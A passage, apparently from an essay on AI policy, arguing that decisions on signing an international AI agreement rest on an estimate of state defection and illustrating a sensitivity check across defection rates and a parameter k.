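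Deciding whether to sign an AI agreement requires some estimate of the chance of defection, even for someone who refuses to use a base rate. An official who says that an agreement is pointless because AI has no precedent is assuming a very high chance of defection or a very low value of *k*, while one who sees no precedent but wants to sign anyway is assuming something more favourable. Both are guessing, and neither has given others a way to check the guess. An estimate that starts at 25 percent and rises to 44 for stated reasons may well be wrong, but a critic can say which step to change.

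This reply does not show that the base rate is accurate. A rate taken from six treaties can look more reliable than it is, and people tend to stay too close to the first figure they hear. For an unfamiliar technology, it is better to assume a wide range of rates and check whether the decision changes within it. If *k* is 0.3, the agreement reduces risk at every possible defection rate. If *k* is −0.5, it reduces risk at a defection rate of 44 percent but increases it at 80 percent, so whether signing makes the world safer could depend on how far the precedents can be trusted.
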